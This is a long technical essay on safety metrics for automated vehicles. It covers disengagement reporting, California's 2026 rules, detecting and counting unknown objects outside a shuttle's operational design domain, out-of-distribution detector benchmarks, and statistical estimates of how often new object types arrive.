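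One objection to measuring miles per disengagement is that some miles are much easier than others. In a first-hand account on HackerNoon, a member of the self-driving truck company Starsky explains that the company could have engaged its system only where it performed best and claimed very long runs without a disengagement. The claim would have been true but would have revealed little about what the trucks could do. Starsky had seen the metric distort behaviour inside the company, where a status board displayed it.

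Each company also had its own definition of a reportable disengagement, according to Khan and colleagues, who found that Waymo disregarded those where its simulations predicted no bad outcome. The Autoware study counted every unplanned takeover that changed the vehicle's motion, including deadlocks and unnecessary interventions. Its rate of 0.127 per km is about 204 per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times Waymo's figure for 2018. Waymo's cars were no doubt much better, but nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the counting. Leaving out the six unnecessary takeovers would lower the Autoware rate by a fifth.

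Using the disengagement rate as a score could also make testing more dangerous. A company that wants a lower rate can encourage its drivers to wait longer before taking over, even though an early takeover is often the safest response when a driver is unsure.

If a company keeps its routes, drivers and definition of a disengagement the same, a falling disengagement rate suggests that the software is getting better at those routes. It doesn't show how dangerous the remaining failures are, or whether the vehicle would cope on a different street.

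Koopman accepts the case against the disengagement rate but still finds disengagements useful. In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), he treats them as raw data from which engineers should pick out the surprises. A surprise reveals a condition nobody had considered. Unlike a software bug, which is a mistake to fix, it requires the developer to change the requirements, retrain the perception system or find some other remedy.

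A developer may therefore learn less from a hundred takeovers for a known weakness at one junction than from one takeover for an object that nobody recognised. Koopman also wants developers to investigate near misses and odd behaviour that seemed harmless, because a test driver doesn't take over for everything the vehicle gets wrong. However, somebody has to analyse every event that might be a surprise, and a company under pressure to release its product has an incentive to classify doubtful cases as bugs.

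### California's current rules

California no longer asks for disengagement reports. On 28 April 2026, the state approved new regulations that focus on system failures, vehicle immobilisations and hard braking, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and did not provide meaningful safety insights.

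The California DMV's new text requires companies that test with a driver to report every takeover in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This is a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving. The monthly reports must give each event's time, coordinates and underlying cause, with a description that a non-technical person can understand. Companies must report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can no longer leave out an event because a simulated version ended well.

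The duty starts 120 days after the regulations take effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if they took effect on the day of approval. The December 2025 draft required quarterly reports from companies with a permit to deploy vehicles commercially, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

The braking reports may be more useful for finding missing hazards. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, companies must report any automated braking that exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second and reduces speed by 3 m/s or more. They must also state the type of object the system perceived, with "no recognized object" as one option. An engineer looking for false detections or unknown objects could start with those events. However, the 35 mph threshold excludes many city streets, and a shuttle that stays on slow roads would never have to file a braking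 report.

Driverless vehicles have no test driver to take over, so their developers must learn about hazards from other events. Companies testing them in California must report immobilisations each month, including whether the vehicle blocked emergency services or stopped on rail tracks. Other problems become public through incidents. In late 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after some had driven through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). ODD taxonomies normally include roadworks, so this was more likely a known hazard with inadequate mitigation than an unforeseen one.

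The new definition of a reportable failure is clearer than the old one but may exclude the events that matter most for checking a hazard log. If a test driver takes over because the shuttle has classified a delivery robot as a box, every component may be working as its engineers intended. The company could reasonably decide that no malfunction or degradation occurred and leave the takeover out of its monthly report. To find hazards missing from its log, the company would still have to keep its own record of every disengagement, including those it no longer has to report to the state.

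## Recognising unknown objects and deciding when they are ODD violations

To keep such a record for unknown objects, a developer has to decide which encounters to count and then notice them. The software's own labels are little help because they are least reliable for objects it was not trained to recognise.

### Four cases that can look alike in a log

Suppose the shuttle's log contains an object with a doubtful label. Any of four situations could have produced it:

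| Situation | Example | ODD violation? |
|---|---|---|
| The taxonomy has no class for the object | A delivery robot crosses the square | Yes, unless the ODD admits generic obstacles and the robot is within their limits |
| The class is known but the view is unusual | A pedestrian carries a bicycle | No, unless the ODD excludes it |
| The software misreads an ordinary object | It labels a dog as a bag | No, this is a perception failure inside the ODD |
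| The shuttle safely avoids an obstacle it can't classify | Something low and dark lies on the paving | It depends on what the object was |

Whether an object is an ODD violation depends on the object and the ODD description, not on the software's label or the outcome. A robot outside the shuttle's taxonomy is still outside it even if the shuttle passes safely. If the shuttle hits a dog after mistaking it for a bag, that is a failure inside the ODD.

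Unusual views are the hardest to sort. Koopman points out that a person carrying a bicycle is different from a bicycle carrying a person, and that a person may be lying in the road. Adee, Gansch and colleagues at Bosch found cars loaded on a trailer in their lidar recordings (*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, 2021). Any taxonomy already includes the class "car", so the usual remedy is more training data. But a car on a trailer doesn't steer or brake by itself, so a developer whose software predicts movement from the class might reasonably add a new class for it.

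When the software can't classify an obstacle, someone should look at the recording before deciding whether it was an ODD violation. If the recording shows a mattress, the taxonomy lacks a class for it, but if it shows a person crouching in a dark coat, the taxonomy already covers people and the perception software needs improving.

### Strict and generic readings of the ODD

On the strict reading, the ODD includes only the object classes in the taxonomy, so any other object puts the vehicle outside the ODD. This reading fits a restrictive description and gives the clear boundary that ASAM wants. It's also easy to apply, since a reviewer only has to compare the object with a list.

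Streets are full of objects nobody would list. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) cites an AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimate that road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes a year between 2011 and 2014. A developer can't list every ladder, bucket and burst bag, but also can't reasonably sell a vehicle that is outside its ODD whenever it meets an unlisted object.

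The alternative is to include objects in the ODD by their physical properties or behaviour. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists falling objects, wind-blown objects, cargo spills and "uncontrolled moving objects" alongside specific entries such as farm animals. The shuttle's developer could add an entry for any object between 20 cm and 2 m tall that is stationary or moving at up to 6 km/h. A delivery robot would then be inside the ODD at 5 km/h but outside it at 12 km/h.

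Such an entry needs measurable limits. Without them, it would include everything, and no object could cause a violation. The entry also implies that the shuttle can handle every object within those limits, which the developer has to support with tests. Treating a robot as an obstacle may be enough to avoid hitting it, but not to predict that it will wait at the kerb and then cross.

A generic entry also changes how the developer should record a mistake. If the shuttle labels a slow robot as a dog, this is an undetected ODD violation under the strict reading. Under the generic reading, it is a perception failure inside the ODD, because the shuttle should have been able to handle the robot.

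It seems best to put the generic entry in the ODD and keep the taxonomy for named classes. The robot then remains an unknown object even when the encounter isn't a violation, and the developer can count unknown objects and violations separately. The violation count helps show whether the vehicle was where it was designed to operate, while the unknown-object count shows whether the street is changing, which a wide generic entry would otherwise hide.

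### What a vehicle can monitor as it drives

Runtime ODD monitoring compares current conditions with the ODD during a trip. This is simple for rain if the vehicle has a good sensor. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a safety argument for automated trucks driving between logistics hubs. The argument requires the truck to classify each ODD condition correctly, recognise when conditions are no longer permitted, and then carry out the minimal risk manoeuvre. The suggested SPI for classification is the rate at which the truck fails to detect snowfall.

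No instrument measures unfamiliarity the way a rain sensor measures rain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, explains that the ODD of a whole system does not always match the range of data that a machine-learning component can handle. A familiar object in strange light may be far from the training data but well inside the ODD. An unknown object, such as a delivery robot, may closely resemble the training data because it looks like a litter bin.

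Some monitors therefore learn where the perception software is reliable. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) derives a readable ODD specification from the conditions in which an object detector worked well on its training data. Sun's *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022) feeds results from earlier validation into a Bayesian network that warns of likely failures during a trip. These methods can warn that a stretch of road is difficult, but they don't identify individual objects missing from the taxonomy.

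### Signals that flag a candidate

Low classification confidence is the most obvious signal. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* suggests tracking how often it occurs, along with how often a safety-relevant object flickers between classes. The shuttle might label the robot as a dog, then a bin, then a dog again within a second. Distance, dirt on a lens and partial views also cause low confidence and flickering, so most of the objects flagged this way will be ordinary.

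Engineers should record these signals before the tracking software smooths them out. A tracker can keep tracking an object through a missed frame, which is useful for driving. But Koopman warns that this can also hide clusters of failures linked to a certain type of object.

Disagreement between sensors can reveal objects that one of them missed. If a vehicle has three types of sensor and follows the majority, it may behave safely when one is wrong. The outvoted result is still worth logging, especially if the same sensor keeps failing on the same kind of object.

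Prediction errors can expose mistakes that the classifier makes with high confidence. The software predicts where each object will be, waits a fraction of a second or longer, and compares the prediction with what happened. If an object classified as a pedestrian goes from standing still to 20 mph, it could be a sprinter, but Koopman thinks it more likely that rental scooters have arrived in town. This check doesn't help with a mattress, because a mattress stays where the software predicts.

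Developers can also specify what is familiar and flag everything else. Saxena, Grundt and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations*, write known situations as logical formulas in a catalogue. A situation *σ* is novel if it satisfies none of the formulas *S* in the catalogue *TC*:

*σ* ⊭ *S* for every *S* in *TC*

The vehicle records sensor data from the moment its situation matches nothing in the catalogue until it matches something again. This saves a lot of storage, since a vehicle with cameras, radar and lidar generates around 5 GB per second. Saxena and colleagues demonstrated the method in the CARLA simulator with three situations on a two-lane highway. Their example contained only cars and lanes. The monitor also depends on what the perception software reports, so if that software labels a robot as a car, the situation may match the catalogue and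 the vehicle won't record it.

### The score and the threshold

Out-of-distribution detectors look for inputs that differ from the training data. Open-set detectors similarly allow for objects outside the known classes. Both usually calculate a score and compare it with a threshold.

Max Logit is one of the simplest. For each known class, a classifier produces a number called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. If even the highest logit is low, the input doesn't look much like anything the classifier knows. For an input *x* with logits *z*ₖ(*x*), the score is

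*s*(*x*) = −max *z*ₖ(*x*), taken over all known classes *k*

The detector flags *x* as unknown if *s*(*x*) is above a threshold *τ*. Suppose a car has a highest logit of 9 and a delivery robot has a highest logit of 3. Their scores are −9 and −3, so a threshold of −5 flags only the robot. A threshold of −10 flags both, and a threshold of −2 flags neither. Lowering the threshold finds more unknown objects but also causes more false alarms.

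Nekrasov and colleagues tested Max Logit and four other methods on lidar data. They recorded 70 sequences with unusual objects, using a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras. For 68 of the sequences, they placed the objects on quiet roads and checked that none resembled anything in the training data. The other two sequences show objects they came across while driving, such as a bucket on a highway. The evaluation covers objects within 50 metres that have at least five lidar points.

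| Method | How it recognises the unfamiliar | Ordinary points flagged when it finds 95% of unusual points | Unusual objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensemble | Compares three separately trained models | 58% | 17% |
| Void Classifier | Learns from unlabelled regions of the training data | 79% | 18% |
| Max Logit | Looks for a low highest logit | 81% | 26% |
| MC Dropout | Repeats part of the calculation 50 times with random changes | 82% | 2% |
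| RbA | Looks for points that no known class claims | 100% | 24% |

These are poor results. A single scan has about 100,000 points, and perhaps a few dozen of them belong to an unusual object. Max Logit would also flag about 81,000 ordinary points in order to find 95 per cent of those few dozen, so no developer could use that threshold on the road.

The last column counts whole objects, and an object counts as found only if the detected region overlaps it sufficiently. Max Logit found the most, but the published scores imply about 89 false objects for every correct one. The ensemble found fewer, but with only about 12 false objects per correct one. For braking, a developer would probably prefer the ensemble, because needless braking is dangerous. When the aim is only to count unknown objects, extra false alarms just take up reviewers' time, so it makes sense to use a lower threshold for saving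 recordings than for braking.

Any sensible threshold will miss some failures. In one scan, the software labelled a chair on the road as "other vehicle" with high certainty. A threshold low enough to flag the chair would also flag many real vehicles.

### Camera benchmarks and language models

Unknown objects are easier to find in camera images, though current detectors still miss many. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, SynOE-OD, with an open-vocabulary detector, which searches an image for whatever a text prompt describes and needs no special training on unusual objects. The comparison uses OoDIS, a benchmark that tests whether a detector can locate individual unusual objects in street scenes.

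SynOE-OD uses language and image models to prepare its training data. ChatGPT generated a list of 90 types of object that would be unusual in a street, and an image generator painted them into photographs. An open-vocabulary detector then checked that each object had appeared and drew a box around it. SynOE-OD trains an ordinary detector on these pictures, with one extra class for all the unusual objects.

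The scores below are average precision, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, over all thresholds. A perfect detector would score 100. The SynOE-OD row gives the best of three versions for each test set:

| Method | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-vocabulary detector | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| SynOE-OD | 57.6 | 29.4 | 39.2 |

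The improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from training on object types that also appear in the test sets. Twenty of the 90 types overlapped, and removing them from training lowered one version's scores by at most 1.5 points. Another version lost 3.6 points on one test set, but it lost slightly more when the team instead removed 20 types that were in none of the test sets.

Ilyas and colleagues also published the raw counts for one version of the detector, including results on another test set, LostAndFound:

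| Test set | Found | Missed | False detections | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 474 | 83 | 471 | 85% |
| LostAndFound | 1,245 | 683 | 2,565 | 65% |
| RoadAnomaly | 419 | 312 | 1,222 | 57% |

The differences between test sets are as important as the averages. RoadObstacle images are much like the training images, showing the view ahead from a car's camera with objects scattered on the road. RoadAnomaly contains web photographs, some of them with dense groups such as a flock of sheep. A developer who quoted the 85 per cent figure for a new city would be assuming that the city's unusual objects resemble those in RoadObstacle. The test sets were also built to contain unusual objects. Ordinary driving has long stretches without any, so a larger share of detections there would be false.

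An ordinary detector, trained only on known classes, found just 25 per cent of the objects in RoadObstacle even when the team accepted any label. It had learned to treat everything outside those classes as background. Methods that score a detector's boxes can't recover the objects it missed, because it drew no boxes around them.

Open-vocabulary detectors avoid part of this problem, but someone still has to write the prompt, and people can't name objects they haven't thought of. General words help only in some cases. When Ilyas and colleagues renamed the extra class from "OOD" to "anomaly" in a version that takes text input, its score rose by 5.5 points on RoadAnomaly but fell by 1.7 points on LostAndFound.

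*2COOOL* (2025), a workshop on road hazards missing from training labels, suggests that a model combining vision and language might identify an unusual object from its broad knowledge of the web. *ALOOD* (2026) applies a language model's representations to lidar, using only the text half of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. But *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 40,000 pairs of objects and categories and found that they still did notably worse on out-of-distribution objects, even when the categories were common. This result is most relevant to unusual views, where a model may know an object's name but still fail to recognise it.

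### Disagreement between two driving systems

Some vehicles have redundant driving channels, each with its own perception and planning. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes Daruma, a design that checks each channel's planned path against the other channels' models of the surroundings. If one channel's path crosses a space where another channel has detected an object, the vehicle can switch to the safer path even though no component has broken.

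Selva Kumar (2024), in *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, tested this kind of comparison at TU Delft with the chipmaker NXP. Two driving programs, LAV and TFuse, ran side by side on six routes in CARLA, covering 8.24 km in about eight hours. The software calculated how closely they agreed about the vehicle's position, surrounding objects and planned paths, and combined these scores to identify three hazardous scenarios:

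| Scenario | Present | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle follows too closely | 73 | 69 | 4 | 6 |
| The automated vehicle follows too closely | 25 | 18 | 7 | 10 |
| The channels disagree about the vehicle's position | 21 | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | 119 | 104 | 15 | 16 |

The software found 87 per cent of the scenarios, and 87 per cent of its alarms were correct. The thesis gives about 82 and 85 per cent because its averages give the three types equal weight. Some false alarms occurred at red lights or when an oncoming vehicle seemed to be on a collision course during a turn. In several misses, a score approached its threshold without crossing it. Selva Kumar tuned the thresholds by hand for this test bench and notes that another system might need different ones.

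None of the three scenarios is an encounter with an unknown object, so the percentages can't be used as a detection rate for delivery robots. The experiment is more useful as evidence about comparing channels. The results were scored against what the two channels together had perceived, which didn't always match what was in the simulator. On the first route, the channels mistook stationary objects such as dustbins for moving ones that were following the vehicle. The software was scored as fully correct for finding ten cases of another vehicle following too closely, although someone watching the simulator saw only six.

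On the third route, both channels missed the same bicycle, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. Two channels trained with the same object taxonomy could easily both miss delivery robots. Channels can also disagree for reasons unrelated to unknown objects. TFuse could not detect objects behind the vehicle, so its object count differed from LAV's whenever something appeared there.

### From a flag to a count

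A flag only means that something may have been unusual. People have to review the flags to produce a count, and the developer should write the rules for counting before they start.

Reviewers should first decide what the object was, preferably without seeing the software's label, and then assign it to one of the four cases. Adee and colleagues divided the work similarly when they looked for conditions that degrade lidar perception. A statistical test flagged scenes that were improbable under their sensor model, and experts decided whether each was an acceptable random occurrence or revealed a new condition. If the experts proposed a condition, the team added it to the model and checked whether the test flagged fewer scenes. One flagged scene contained labelling errors in the reference data, so reviewers should also be able to conclude that the recording or its labels were wrong.

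The next step is to merge repeated sightings. If the shuttle's software runs ten times a second and the robot is in view for 12 seconds, the software can raise 120 flags for one encounter. Selva Kumar merged detections of the same scenario that continued for a long time. A rule based only on time can split one robot into two when a van briefly hides it, or merge two robots that cross one after the other. Reviewers can correct these errors by also using positions and images.

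A workable definition of an encounter is one vehicle passing one physical object once. If three shuttles each pass the same abandoned mattress, there are three encounters, because each shuttle had to deal with it. The developer should also record that all three involved the same mattress. Otherwise, a single item left out overnight could look like a sudden change in the neighbourhood.

Reviewers then name the type of object, using a description such as "six-wheeled delivery robot, knee-high, about 5 km/h" rather than "unknown object 47", so that an engineer can find other examples. Names should stay provisional until there are enough examples to define a class. Once a developer has formalised a new entry, as in the catalogue by Saxena and colleagues, they can check it against the old recordings, where the encounter that prompted the entry should now match it.

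After a developer adds "delivery robot" to the taxonomy, later robots are no longer unknown objects, so the count of unknown objects will fall even if just as many robots are on the street. Each recorded object therefore needs to be stored with the taxonomy version that applied at the time, and a developer comparing two years should classify the objects from both years with the same version.

Finally, the developer has to record exposure, which is the amount of driving in which the vehicle could have raised a flag. If the monitor was off for 10,000 of 60,000 km, the exposure is 50,000 km. The record should include the route, time of day, software version and threshold. It must also include trips without any flags, because the developer can't calculate a rate from interesting recordings alone.

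### Why undetected violations matter most

A vehicle that recognises that an object is unknown can slow down, leave more room or stop. Otherwise, it carries on after mislabelling the object or failing to detect it. If it detects nothing, the rest of the software has "nothing to act on", as Ilyas and colleagues put it. Undetected violations are therefore likely to be more dangerous than detected ones, and they are also missing from the count.

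A fall in the number of flags can be misleading, because an update that makes the classifier more confident may also make the vehicle miss more unknown objects. Before treating a lower count as an improvement, the developer needs to know the detected fraction, the share of actual unknown objects that the vehicle flagged. The developer can estimate this fraction in three practical ways, each with a different bias.

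Koopman suggests incident analysis for ODD violations. This method finds the cases that matter most for safety but leaves out harmless ones. Undetected objects are also more likely than detected ones to cause an incident, so the fraction of objects that were detected will probably be lower among incidents than on the road as a whole.

Offline relabelling avoids that bias. People label a random sample of recordings without seeing the flags, and the developer counts how many of the unknown objects they found had been flagged. But this takes a lot of work. If the shuttles meet one unknown object every 8,000 km, labellers would have to go through about 80,000 km of recordings to find ten. Nekrasov and colleagues needed about six hours to label and refine each scene in the lidar benchmark.

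A developer can reduce the labelling work by sampling more heavily from recordings with hard braking or scores just below the threshold, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling. A larger model running offline could also search the recordings first, though it may miss some of the same objects as the vehicle. Labellers cannot find objects that the sensors didn't capture.

Seeding objects is the quickest option. The developer places unusual objects on a track or closed road, drives past them and counts how many the system flags. The developer knows how many objects are there, and engineers can repeat the test after every software update. The weakness is that engineers will seed objects they have thought of, at distances and in light that suit the test. Asking people outside the perception team to choose the objects would help a little.

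### Correcting a raw count

Suppose the shuttles drive 120,000 km with the monitor running and raise 60 flags after merging. Reviewers confirm 12 as unknown objects and reject the other 48 as false alarms. In a separate test, the shuttles flag 32 of 40 seeded objects, so the detected fraction is 0.8.

If *F* is the number of merged flags, *p* the share that reviewers confirm and *d* the detected fraction, the corrected count is

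*N* = *F* × *p* / *d* = 60 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 15

The result is 12.5 unknown objects per 100,000 km. Counting all the raw flags would have given 50, and counting only the confirmed objects 10. In this example, the false alarms distort the count far more than the misses, but reviewers can remove false alarms by looking at the recordings, while the misses have to be estimated.

Forty seeded objects give only a rough estimate of the detected fraction, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 65 to 90 per cent. That interval puts the corrected count between 13 and 18, before allowing for chance variation in how many objects the shuttles met.

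The mix of objects matters as well. Suppose 30 of the seeded objects were large, of which the shuttles flagged 27, and 10 were small, of which they flagged 5. If six of the 12 confirmed objects on the street were large and six were small, the developer should correct each group separately:

*N* = 6 / 0.9 + 6 / 0.5 ≈ 19

The overall fraction of 0.8 gave too low a count because the test had a larger share of easy objects than the street.

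The camera results show how large this error can be in real data. On RoadObstacle, the detector found 474 of 557 objects, a detected fraction of 0.85. If a developer divided the 419 objects the detector found on RoadAnomaly by that fraction, the corrected count would be 492. The actual number was 731, so the estimate would be a third too low even if reviewers had removed every false detection.

Dividing the confirmed count by the detected fraction cannot correct for a type of object that the monitor never flags. If the shuttle confidently labels every delivery robot as a dog, the confirmed count for robots is zero, and dividing it by 0.8 still gives zero. The developer would learn about the robots only from relabelled recordings, an incident or someone who had seen one on the square.

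## Estimating how often unknown objects arrive

The arrival rate is the number of confirmed encounters with unknown objects divided by the recorded exposure. If the shuttles drive 200,000 km with the monitor running and reviewers confirm 40 encounters, the rate is 20 per 100,000 km, before any correction for objects the monitor missed. It is harder to work out how far the true rate might be from 20, and whether it will stay the same.

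### The rate and its margin of error

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson process, in which events happen independently of one another at a constant average rate. If the rate is *λ* per kilometre and the exposure is *E* kilometres, the probability of *x* events is

P(*x*) = (*λE*)ˣ e^(−*λE*) / *x*!

For 40 events in 200,000 km, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 28.6 to 54.5 events, or about 14 to 27 per 100,000 km. A developer who measures 20 per 100,000 km one year and 25 the next has therefore not shown that unknown objects are arriving more often.

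A count of zero still gives an upper limit on the rate. The probability of no events is e^(−*λE*), which falls to 5 per cent when *λ* = −ln(0.05) / *E*, or about 3 / *E*. If the shuttles had met no unknown objects in 200,000 km, the upper limit would be 1.5 per 100,000 km. Lowering it to one per million km would require 3 million km without an event, which would take ten shuttles about eight years if each covered 100 km a day.

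*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that if the true rate were higher than this limit, the chance of seeing no events would be at most 5 per cent. People often misread the limit as meaning that the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of being lower, but that statement would require a belief about the rate before the test began.

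For any number of events *x*, the lower limit on the average distance between events is

*D*min = 2*E* / *χ*²

where *χ*² is the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with 2(*x* + 1) degrees of freedom. A German reliability consultancy used this bound to compare the crash rates of Waymo's driverless taxis and human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, according to JHP's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025). With no events in 200,000 km, it gives 400,000 / 5.99, or about 67,000 km between events, which is the same limit of 1.5 per 100,000 km.

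These intervals are too narrow if events come in clusters. A street festival might bring ten strange objects to the square in one afternoon, and three shuttles might pass the same abandoned mattress. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, measured clustering in California's disengagement reports with a ratio *φ*, which is about 1 for a Poisson process and higher when counts vary more than that process predicts. Waymo's monthly counts had a *φ* of 2.03. The standard error grows by a factor of √*φ*, so if the shuttles' encounters were equally clustered, the interval would widen to about 13 to 31 per 100,000 km.

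### Repeated types and new types

Forty encounters with unknown objects could all involve the same type of delivery robot, or each could involve a different type of object. The robots would require only one new class in the object taxonomy, while 40 different types would suggest that the street has many more. The developer should therefore estimate the rate of all unknown-object events separately from the rate at which new types appear.

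Suppose the reviewers' names for the 40 objects give this record:

| Times seen | Number of types | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (delivery robots) | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| **Total** | 24 | 40 |

The shuttles have met 24 new types in 200,000 km, an average of 12 per 100,000 km. But that average includes the first weeks, when almost every unknown object was new. A better estimate of the current rate comes from a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) describes its use in estimating how likely a word is to appear in a document, including words that never appeared in the sample. The probability that the next event is of an unseen type is

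*P*₀ = *f*₁ / *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *n* is the number of events. Here it is 18 / 40, or 0.45. Multiplying by the overall rate of 20 gives 9 new types per 100,000 km.

The number of types seen once can be used to estimate the chance that the next encounter will be with a new type. Suppose each of the 40 encounters was equally likely to have come last. The last encounter would have been new if it was with any of the 18 objects seen once, but not if it was with a delivery robot, because eleven others would have come before it. The last encounter therefore had an 18 in 40 chance of being new, and the next should have about the same chance. This reasoning assumes that the order of encounters doesn't matter, which is false if new products are reaching the street.

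When the developer adds delivery robots to the taxonomy, 12 encounters drop out of the record and the rate of unknown objects falls from 20 to 14 per 100,000 km. New types still arrive at 9 per 100,000 km, so the chance that the next unknown object is of a new type rises to 18 / 28, or 0.64. A manager who watched only the total rate would see a 30 per cent improvement, although the change did nothing about objects that nobody has seen yet.

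Unlike the capture–recapture estimate for hazards, Good–Turing doesn't require an estimate of how many types exist. It estimates only how often unseen types turn up, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the missing probability mass. The estimate is slightly too high on average, but in this example the bias is only about 0.006, far smaller than the sampling error. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.23 to 0.67, so the shuttle's developer knows only that new types make up a substantial share of arrivals.

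*A Natural Law of Succession* warns that Good–Turing performs poorly with small samples. The full formula gives the probability that the next event belongs to a type seen exactly *i* times as (*i* + 1)*f*ᵢ₊₁ / *n*. Delivery robots have appeared 12 times in the record, but the formula gives zero probability that the next object is one because no type has appeared 13 times. The estimate for unseen types is much steadier because it uses 18 types instead of one, but a developer with only five or six events shouldn't rely on it either.

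### How finely to divide the types

The result also depends on how broadly the reviewers named the objects. If they had used broader names that joined eight of the single sightings into four pairs, ten types would remain with one sighting each. The estimated chance of a new type would fall to 0.25 and the rate to 5 per 100,000 km, even though the shuttles had met the same objects.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, examined this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 1,533 short recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 states by adding the sensor's tilt, and then into 78 by adding movement intensity. The share of data in poorly supported states rose with each finer division. With still finer states, about 95 per cent of the data lay in states with fewer than five examples. The figure was similar for diagnoses in 275 hospital admissions.

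These percentages come from observed frequencies, which give an unseen state a probability of zero. The 95 per cent therefore measures how thinly the data cover the states that occurred, and is not a Good–Turing estimate of what is missing. Neither dataset concerns driving, but the threshold is a useful addition because one example is seldom enough to train a detector. In the shuttle's record, the chance that the next unknown object belongs to a type seen at most once is 0.45 + 2 × 5 / 40, or 0.70.

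Pal and colleagues also split overall accuracy into supported and unsupported parts. If the shuttle responded safely to 99 per cent of repeated types and 80 per cent of new ones, its overall rate of safe responses to unknown objects would be 0.55 × 99 + 0.45 × 80, or about 90 per cent. Further practice with delivery robots could raise this rate by less than one percentage point.

The rule for matching hazards to log entries also applies to object types. Two objects belong to one type only if the same change to the vehicle would deal with both. A stray shopping trolley and an abandoned pushchair might share a type if the shuttle only has to avoid them.

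### Reliability growth models

Koopman took the idea of tracking surprises from software reliability growth modelling, which engineers have used for more than 40 years to decide when to stop testing a program. In the simplest case, a team tests a release every week, fixes the bugs it finds and plots how many there were. If the weekly number falls to nearly zero, more testing of the same kind will find few bugs, and the team may decide to ship.

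*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* applies the same reasoning to surprises, which include unknown objects. If surprises arrive every hour in testing, the developer should expect about the same rate in the first weeks of deployment. If none has arrived in thousands of hours of testing, they are unlikely to arrive every hour after deployment. By the Poisson bound, 3,000 hours without a surprise give an upper limit of one per 1,000 hours. Koopman adds that the developer must really be looking for surprises.

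A growth model fits a curve to the cumulative count so that engineers can extrapolate it. JHP, working with the simulation company dSPACE, applied the Crow–AMSAA model to driving scenarios. Instrumented cars record traffic, software compares each scenario with a database, and the developer notes when each new one appears. In the model, the expected number of new scenarios after distance *t* is

*N*(*t*) = *at*ᵇ

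and the current rate is *b* × *N*(*t*) / *t*. If *b* is below 1, new scenarios are becoming rarer. The report gives no fitted numbers, but the shuttle's record can show how the calculation works.

Suppose 15 of the 24 new types appeared in the first 100,000 km and 9 in the second. Then *b* = ln(24/15) / ln 2, or about 0.68, and the current rate is about 8 new types per 100,000 km. The Good–Turing estimate, which ignores the order of events, was 9. The model predicts about 7.6 new types in the next 100,000 km.

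The choice of curve includes an assumption about how many events remain. The Gompertz and Weibull curves level off, which implies that the events will eventually run out. The Crow–AMSAA and Musa–Okumoto curves keep rising, the latter with the logarithm of time. A limit on their number is plausible for bugs in a fixed program but doubtful for objects on a street, because people keep making new ones.

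### Testing for a trend

Before fitting a curve, the developer should check whether the rate of new types has changed. If the rate is constant, each new type is equally likely to fall in either half of the driving, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9 would happen by chance about 31 per cent of the time. With 24 new types, the split would have to reach 18 to 6 for that probability to fall below 5 per cent. The prediction of 7.6 new types therefore assumes a decline that may not exist, and a constant rate would give a prediction of 12.

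When exposure varies from month to month, a regression does the same job. Pan and colleagues modelled the number of disengagements in month *t* as a Poisson count with mean

*x*ₜ e^(*α* + *βt*)

where *x*ₜ is the number of miles driven that month. A negative *β* means that the rate per mile is falling. They applied this to Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019, and widened the standard errors to allow for clustering.

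Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, had earlier fitted growth curves to the same 479 disengagements, vehicle by vehicle:

| Developer | Events | Miles | Trend in the best growth curve (Hong and colleagues) | Monthly change in rate (Pan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.71 million | Falling | −2.1%, not distinguishable from zero |
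| Cruise | 154 | 1.28 million | Falling | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.19 million | Falling steeply | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.10 million | Constant | +0.8%, not distinguishable from zero |

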